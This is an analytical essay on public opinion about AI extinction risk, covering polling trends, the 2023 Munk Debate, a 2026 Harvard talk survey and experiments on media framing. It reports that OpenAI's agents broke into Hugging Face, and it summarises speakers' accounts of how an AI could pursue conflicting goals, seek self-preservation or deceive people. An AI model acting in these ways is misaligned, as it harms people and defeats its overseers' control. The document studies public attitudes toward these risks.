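In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Politico's 2026 figure was similar, at 63 per cent, but the questions differed, so the two results don't show that opinion was stable. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time and that comparable results over many years are rare.

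The most useful repeated question on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November the share was 43 per cent, according to YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36 per cent in a survey that ended on 3 December 2024. The 7-point fall from November 2023 is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

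Concern later rose again between March and the middle of 2025, according to YouGov. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45 to 44 per cent).

YouGov's surveys offer little support for the idea that the warnings of 2023 caused a lasting rise in public fear. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement after the April survey, yet concern was slightly lower in November and much lower a year later. The statement may have raised concern briefly between the surveys, or kept it from falling further. The pause letter and GPT-4, both released in March 2023, may already have raised it before the April survey.

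Broader questions show a similar recovery in concern. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and was 53 per cent in September.

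Most of that increase therefore came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Coxon resigned. Those events seem to have had little effect on how people expected AI to affect their daily lives, although they may have changed opinions about extinction. The earlier rise has other possible causes, including people's own experience with AI. By early 2026 only 16 per cent of Americans had not used AI in the previous month, according to the Annenberg survey.

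Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks answers to a repeated question about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. ChatGPT spread and AI became a daily subject in the news during the same period as the rise, so the polls cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the debate about it. The latest survey, in June 2026, came before the summer's incidents.

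Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that the public largely believes AI leaders' warnings, since only 26 per cent of respondents thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. But in the same month, 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people may have come to share these leaders' fears independently, and almost half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in April 2023.

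### Agreement with the extinction statement

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, showed American voters a sentence almost identical to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 70 per cent agreed.

That figure probably exaggerates how many people feared extinction. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, particularly if they have no firm opinion, and this statement is unusually hard to reject. Like the researchers who signed the original, respondents could agree even if they thought the risk was tiny, and they didn't have to say what should receive less attention. The statement also puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already accept as dangers, and this makes AI seem like a similar kind of problem.

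A pollster could measure this effect with a simple experiment, giving half the sample the statement and the other half its opposite, for example that governments have more important things to worry about than extinction from AI. If 70 per cent agreed with the first and 60 per cent with the second, presumably at least 30 per cent of people would agree with whichever statement they were given.

People seem much less alarmed by AI when they have to compare it with other dangers. In one 2023 survey of American adults, about 4 per cent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes worried more people than AI did. In August 2025, when respondents could choose up to three likely causes, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic, according to YouGov's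 *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

People may not take questions about extinction very literally either. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so anyone afraid of nuclear extinction should have said they were concerned, but many respondents probably took "technology" to mean phones and computers.

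### Party, age and country

In 2023 fear of extinction from AI was almost unrelated to politics, with conservatives slightly more worried than liberals in YouGov's polling. By 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap on AI's risks in general, which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called very serious.

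Other pollsters found less division. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. CBS News found in September 2026 that opinions did not closely follow party. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* found little difference between the parties in the Politico poll, where 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap came mainly from the "significant risk" option, which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose.

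A moderate party gap has therefore probably opened, though its size depends on the question. Statements by prominent political figures may have helped create it. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon has also called for federal action. Democrats' distrust of the Trump administration may also contribute to the gap. In the ABC poll, 92 per cent of them disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and people who expect the government to manage a danger badly may see that danger as larger.

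In the United States, young adults are the most negative about AI's effect on society. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of Americans under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that young adults had become more skeptical on several questions in 2026, including AI's effect on jobs. A threat to jobs may matter more to them because they have longer careers ahead.

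A November 2026 poll in Russia found the opposite age pattern. The firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of people under 30 and 68 per cent of those over 60 thought the fears justified. Overall, 18 per cent called them definitely justified, 41 per cent rather justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. The article puts the total who thought them justified at "more than 60 per cent", but its own figures add up to 59.

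These polls don't prove that young Russians and young Americans see AI differently, because the Russian question was about losing control and the American one was about society in general. Older Americans may also be more frightened than the ABC figures suggest. When Fox News asked voters to describe their reaction to AI in their own words, negative feelings had declined since 2023, with the clear exception of those aged 65 and over.

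Comparisons between countries work better when everyone is asked the same question. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. It asked the same question in 25 countries that year, and the share was about the same in Italy but only 16 per cent in South Korea. The English-language debate on extinction reaches both countries, so it cannot easily explain such a large difference. General attitudes to technology, or trust in the government to regulate it, may matter more.

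### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 15 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed that year.

It is harder to tell whether the public is also more afraid of extinction than researchers are. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, while a third of Americans called the risk "high". A 10 per cent chance could seem high because everyone would die, or low because the disaster probably won't happen. The two results can't be compared without knowing which percentages people would call "high".

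Few researchers or voters mention extinction when they can answer in their own words. In the London survey, only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 10 per cent of voters said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous, down from 16 per cent in 2023, and only 1 per cent mentioned fears from science fiction. Fox asked for a general reaction rather than the greatest worry, but both results suggest that people are far more likely to choose extinction from a list than to bring it up themselves.

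People also see AI as more dangerous to others than to themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 48.6 per cent of Americans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 per cent thought so for the average American. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. People experience AI's effect on their own lives directly but learn about its effect on society mostly from others, including the press, so public debate may influence their opinion of its effect on society more.

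### How much the subject matters to people

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 25 per cent thought so without putting AI among their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent of all voters put AI in their top two.

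This leaves about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. Roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with 6 per cent of all voters. The figures are rounded, so this is only an estimate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people considered it a top issue.

Some respondents may have called extinction likely without really believing it, since an online survey asks for an immediate answer that has no consequences. Others may think extinction is far away or impossible to prevent, and care more about this month's rent or medical bills. People can choose only two top issues, so a worry they would rank third may still be serious, even though Jain's headline says these voters "don't care".

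Pollsters find much greater interest in AI when they raise the subject themselves. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents did not have to rank AI above other issues to give this answer.

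A ranking of fears can mislead if the list has changed. In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults how much they feared various things. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, with 51.9 per cent afraid or very afraid, and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh. Gazzetta.gr's Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* says in its headline that AI has entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. But Chapman had only just added specific questions about AI, so these fears could not have appeared in earlier rankings.

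AI may have become more salient since Jain's survey. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in several midterm election campaigns. But local campaigns against data centres are often about noise or electricity bills, so a voter who names AI as her greatest concern because of a nearby data centre may not have thought about superintelligence.

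## What attending a debate or talk does to an audience's views

Polls seldom show why people hold the views they do about AI risk. The organisers of a debate in Toronto in 2023 and of a talk at Harvard University in 2026 surveyed their audiences before and after. The Toronto audience became slightly less inclined to call AI an existential threat, while the Harvard audience became more worried. Neither event had a comparison group, and the voting system in Toronto broke down.

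### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are public debates that a charitable foundation has run in Toronto since 2008. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the event sold out a large concert hall. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton, so the audience could not simply side with the more distinguished experts.

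Tegmark set out his case beforehand in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He described three ways superhuman AI could wipe people out. It might pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals and kill people as a side effect, much as people have driven species to extinction by clearing forests for money. A murderer might tell an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people were no longer in control or needed.

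Bengio argued on stage that the brain is a machine, and said he knew of no scientific reason why engineers could not build one as intelligent. He had long thought this was far off, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He feared that once the method for building such a machine was widely known, someone might give one the goal of preserving itself.

LeCun called safety an engineering problem. He told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He said engineers would start with machines much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation, and improve them gradually. If they couldn't make a more intelligent machine safe, they wouldn't build it, just as governments had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He said baboons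 and chimpanzees have that desire because they evolved in hierarchies, but orangutans don't.

Mitchell thought the fear of extinction rested on speculation. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines, and she saw no evidence that the new predictions were better. She found it incoherent to imagine a machine that is more intelligent than people in every way but doesn't realize that people asking it to fix climate change don't want it to kill everyone. She also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and bias.

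### Where the sides talked past each other

LeCun denied that AI was an existential threat because he expected engineers to prevent the disaster. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would prevent it. The two sides could still agree completely about the chance of a disaster.

The motion also gave no date. AI research could pose an existential threat even if dangerous AI were a century away and used a method nobody has yet invented. But Mitchell argued mainly that superhuman AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and all four speakers spent time on whether language models like ChatGPT could lead to it.

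The motion also did not define how large a risk must be to count as a threat. Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion, compared the speakers' estimates in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Tegmark put the danger at more than 10 per cent, while LeCun compared it to the risk that an asteroid would wipe out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. A voter who thought the risk was 1 per cent could reasonably have voted either way. Tegmark said in his closing remarks that a threat did not need to be certain, while Mitchell wanted scientific evidence that one existed.

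Mitchell's point about distraction depends on which of these estimates is right. Almost any attention to a one-in-100-million risk is wasted, but a 10 per cent risk deserves attention even if work on bias suffers somewhat. Her argument therefore relies on the risk being tiny, which was the question under debate.

Bengio and Tegmark had a reply to the question of whether a superintelligent machine would misunderstand people, but they never made it clearly. A machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else, as a con man does with his victim. Tegmark came close to saying this when he said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. One reader of von Wendt's post thought the two had missed an opportunity.

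Even attentive listeners got some of the speakers' claims wrong. Von Wendt at first recorded Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for the chance of superhuman AI and that he got it by asking for a show of hands from researchers at a workshop.

### Counting the votes

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting app failed at the end of the evening, so the moderator asked for a show of hands and promised to email ballots to all ticket buyers. The show of hands looked close to a tie among the people visible on video.

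Accounts of the result differ. Von Wendt first saw a final vote of 61 to 39 per cent at the end of the video, and a reader later copied the organiser's updated figures, 64 to 36. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of 3 points and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives them a gain of 4 points. Rounding could explain the difference between 3 and 4 points, because a rise from 32.6 to 36.4 per cent is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, while the rounded figures, 33 and 36, are 3 apart.

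LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them, because the Munk Debates give the win to the side that gains votes. The rule is sensible, since otherwise the more popular side could win before anyone spoke, but it favors the less popular side. Suppose 670 of 1,000 voters support the motion, 330 oppose it, and one in ten on each side switches. The motion loses 67 supporters and gains 33, so its support falls by 3.4 points. Its opponents win even though each side persuaded the same share of the other's supporters.

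Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their minds, but the swing is only the minimum share who did. Among 1,000 voters, support falls by 3 points if 30 people stop supporting the motion and nobody starts. It falls by the same amount if 130 stop and 100 start, in which case 230 people have switched. In principle the number could be as high as 690, if 360 supporters and all 330 opponents switched. The organisers could calculate the real number only by matching each person's two votes.

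The vote also doesn't capture shifts in opinion that don't change how people vote. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 40 to 10 per cent might vote for the motion both times.

It is possible that nobody changed their mind. Many ticket holders probably ignored the email, and von Wendt noted that the number of replies was unknown. If half of the motion's supporters and 57 per cent of its opponents had replied, and all of them had voted as they did before, support would have appeared to fall from 67 to 64 per cent. People who had enjoyed seeing the favourites challenged might easily have been that much more likely to reply.

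The swing, whatever its cause, was small for a Munk Debate. In 33 of these debates with an audience vote up to November 2026, the median swing was 6 points and the largest was 28. The organisers have also miscounted before. In 2018 they announced that Steve Bannon had won over the audience in a debate on populism, but the next day they corrected this and said the vote had not changed.

Von Wendt suggested two reasons why the side he thought weaker had done well, though he called the idea highly speculative. Mitchell's complete dismissal of the danger may have made LeCun seem moderate, and comparisons with past panics about technology may have been easier to follow than arguments about a machine's goals. But the change he was trying to explain may not have happened. His readers disagreed about who had argued better. One preferred LeCun's and Mitchell's points but moved towards Bengio, mostly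 because the other two had told him nothing new. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, whose podcast discussion Chartable describes, thought Tegmark had given no credible account of how extinction would happen.

### What wins a staged debate

Researchers have studied staged debates mostly through Intelligence Squared US, a series whose audience can vote for the motion, against it or "undecided". Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes one debate in the series, on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". At the start, 30 per cent of voters supported the motion, 41 per cent opposed it and 29 per cent were undecided. The Vice reporter voted against the motion and later switched.

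With so many undecided voters, a side can win without converting any opponents. If 19 of the 29 undecided points had gone to the motion and 10 to its opponents, the final vote would have been 49 for and 51 against. The motion would have won because it added more votes than the other side, although most people still opposed it and nobody who started with an opinion had changed it. But in Toronto people had to choose a side at the start, so swings in the two series are hard to compare.

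*Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) analysed 108 Intelligence Squared debates held between 2006 and 2015. In 30 per cent of them, the changes in the two sides' votes differed by less than 10 points. The Munk Debate on AI was similarly close, with one side gaining 3 points and the other losing 3. The study found that winners tended to use the discussion to take up their opponents' points, while losers kept promoting their own. That would fit the complaint that Bengio and Tegmark didn't answer Mitchell directly, but a single debate with an uncertain result can't confirm it.

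The quality of the arguments seems to matter as well as the style. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) tested whether models could predict the winners of such debates from their transcripts. A model that used only features of the speakers' language was right 66 per cent of the time, and one that also used what they talked about was right 74 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. But the model treats a topic as "strong" if it tends to go with winning, so the study measures what persuades an audience rather than what is true. The speakers and audiences at these events are also more educated than usual.

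### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Soares and Yudkowsky had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising objections. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

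Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, telling respondents to assume that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". To calculate an average, they treated each answer as the middle of its range, so an answer of 40–60% counted as 50%.

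Both sets of answers could be matched for 89 people. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. If each of the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 would have gone up only about once in 17,000 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but this doesn't prove that the arguments caused the change.

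People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

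The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the arguments. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher estimates. This is what one would expect if the arguments persuaded people who hadn't heard them before. It also fits the evidence from AI researchers, whose views changed little after weeks of discussing arguments that many already knew.

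The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people who each lowered their estimate by about 20 points, which in the middle of the scale means choosing the next range down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but also call the evidence weak.

The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour listening to one fluent speaker could also make newcomers more confident than their knowledge justifies.

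### Other explanations for the Harvard result

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 audience members agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The talk may have worked because the audience was sympathetic. That sympathy may also have made the effect smaller than it would be elsewhere, since someone who already answers 90 per cent cannot go much higher.

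There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from asking people twice. Some people may also have agreed with the speaker to be polite. The survey was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

Kestin and Soares were also evaluating their own event. The survey measured agreement with a conclusion Soares had just argued for, and his institute campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. They disclose their roles and most of the study's weaknesses, but a researcher with no stake in the event might have asked different questions.

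The question about familiarity, for example, appeared only in the second survey. Attendees who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided that they had known less than they thought, and described their earlier knowledge as "a little". People whose views changed would then be more likely to call themselves newcomers, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

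Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. The total rise among the 89 who answered both surveys was about 570 points, so if none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the mean rise among all 129 would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. It would be zero only if the 40 had lowered their estimates by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely. Their absence therefore probably makes the effect look larger but doesn't account for all of it. Another 24 people answered only the second survey, so it is unknown whether their estimates changed.

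The ranges make individual changes hard to interpret. A person who moved from 59 to 61 per cent counts as having moved 20 points, while one who moved from 41 to 59 doesn't count as having moved. But the rise is too large for everyone to have moved by a single range, so at least a few people must have changed their estimates substantially.

The question was also conditional, so the survey measured how dangerous people thought uncontrolled development would be, not how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who left the talk convinced that governments would have to stop AI companies, and would do so, could have raised her answer while expecting humanity to survive.

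The two events may have moved their audiences in opposite directions because of their formats. At Harvard, Soares was the only guest, and Kestin raised objections as questions for him to answer. In Toronto, LeCun and Mitchell had half the speaking time and wanted to win. But the audiences, the questions and the years also differed, and the Toronto swing may not have been real. A fairer test would assign people at random to hear either Soares alone or Soares with an opponent.

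### Deliberative forums

Some researchers recruit an audience instead of studying people who chose to attend. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to discuss a subject. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. The best versions also survey a similar group that doesn't take part. People can still refuse the invitation, but the result depends much less on who was already interested.

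Meta and Stanford University used this method in October 2023 to ask how AI chatbots should behave. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Afterwards, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to AI. People can evidently learn more about AI without becoming alarmed. But Meta, which makes chatbots, sponsored the forum, and the participants were discussing everyday products. A random sample might react quite differently after a weekend of questioning Bengio and LeCun about extinction.

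### Whether changes last

Soares and Kestin asked their second set of questions the same evening, so their study can't show what the audience thought a month later. Vael Gates's interviewees reported lasting effects months later, but these reports are only their own impressions of how they had changed.

Experiments on other topics have found both short and lasting effects. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomly varied when and where television advertisements for Rick Perry appeared. The advertisements strongly increased his support, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months. The canvassers asked residents to talk about their own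 experience of being judged, so the residents did much of the thinking themselves.

Long discussions can also affect what people do much later. In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five political issues. About a year later, the participants' votes still differed from those of a comparison group. The researchers attributed this mainly to greater interest in politics, which suggests that an event can have a lasting effect even if people forget the arguments they heard.

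The Harvard audience mostly listened, so its change in views may be more like the effect of an advertisement. But the people there had chosen to hear about the subject, and some probably went home with the book. News about AI would also keep reminding them of the talk, and might change their views by itself. Organisers of a popular event could separate the effect of the talk from that of the news fairly cheaply. If 400 people wanted 200 seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery, then survey all 400 the next day and again six months later.

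## Which messages and speakers change public views of AI risk

Most people learn about AI risk from journalists, video makers and films rather than by attending expert debates, and many also form an impression by using a chatbot. In *Where Americans get and trust political information*, Shin (2026) found that traditional media were still Americans' leading source on politics, although social media were growing and some people had begun to turn to AI tools.

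### News and social media

Journalists influence opinion partly by choosing what to cover, since people tend to think about subjects they keep reading about. They also choose which aspects of a subject to emphasize, which researchers call framing. An article on a new AI model could focus on its maker's share price, the jobs it may replace or the chance that people lose control of it. Depending on which article they had read, people would have different things in mind when a pollster asked them about AI.

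Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that, in September 2026, people outside the laboratories increasingly heard insiders' warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probabilities. The article asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This comparison may lead readers to wonder less about how anyone could know the odds of an AI catastrophe and more about why companies are still building the technology.

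Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people make sense of AI while its public meaning keeps changing. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from Verified Twitter accounts. They used a computer model to group words that appear in similar contexts into topics. They also discussed these topics in 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, some in 2021 and some in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

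An interview study found three recurring arguments about AI: whether it comes about through careful design or through adding computing power until new abilities emerge, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether developers should slow down or speed up. The interviewees used familiar frames to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, explaining AI to friends and family, and deciding who is responsible for its effects.

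A frame saves people effort, but it also affects how they interpret later information. Someone who sees AI as a tool, as some experts in Severin Field's survey did, may dismiss warnings about loss of control.

The study is better evidence of what people wrote and said than of what changed anyone's mind. All the interviewees worked in AI, and the articles and posts show what readers could have seen rather than what they believed afterwards. The collection also ends before the security incidents and resignations of 2026.

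Social media let campaigners reach people who would never look for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. For the previous decade, donors who feared existential risk had mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions.

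A popular video creator has an audience that already trusts her. In the 1940s, researchers studying American elections found that voters were influenced mainly by people in their own communities who followed politics, and a familiar presenter may now have a similar influence. But a view shows only that someone started watching. Nobody knows how many people account for those 3.4 million views, or how many of them had changed their minds by the end of the videos.

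### Fiction and first-hand experience

Many people picture superintelligence from films because nobody has seen a real one. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular culture polarises opinion and hides what current systems can do. One said the wonderful stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make AGI very easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. These are experts' opinions about audiences, whom the study did not interview.

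Experiments offer little evidence that frightening films on their own make people afraid of AI. Brewer and Wilson helped to run one in a nationally representative American survey. Some respondents read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems, others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and others read neither. The survey also showed respondents pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or no picture. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those who read the threatening one and 58 per cent among those who read neither.

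Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. Watching it may not be the reason, since people who like new technology probably also like science fiction.

Using AI gives people first-hand evidence that could make its risks seem more or less plausible. Someone who sees a chatbot invent a court case may find the idea of an AI takeover absurd, but a chatbot that seems to have moods may make a takeover easier to imagine. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI in human terms could make speculative AI minds more vivid, but notes that researchers still have to test this.

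Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, compared several explanations of public opinion on AI in a survey of 981 American adults. Trust predicted people's views better than how they coped with AI they found threatening, their media use or their knowledge. This is a correlation, and people may be more trusting because they already like AI. But it suggests that the number of warnings people see will not explain much of what they think.

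### The argument that extinction stories distract people

In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2023, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial from that year, recounts that the journal's editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

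Critics argue that warnings about superintelligence draw attention and money away from present harms, because front-page space, foundation budgets and parliamentary time are limited. They say that a man arrested because of a facial recognition error needs help now, whereas superintelligence may never exist. They add that stories about all-powerful machines suit AI companies, because they turn lawmakers' attention to future systems instead of those already on sale.

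Swoboda and colleagues reply that critics have to show that each supposed effect is happening, that talk of existential risk is causing it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. They accept, for example, that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. But they question whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent, since the heads of such large companies would probably have had lawmakers' attention anyway. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

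*Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to pay some attention to the risk of extinction, but it does not show that doing so has no downsides.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on 10,800 ordinary readers in three online experiments in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

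Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

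The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
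| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in six of the seven comparisons, though mostly by amounts that could easily be due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted readers from immediate harms.

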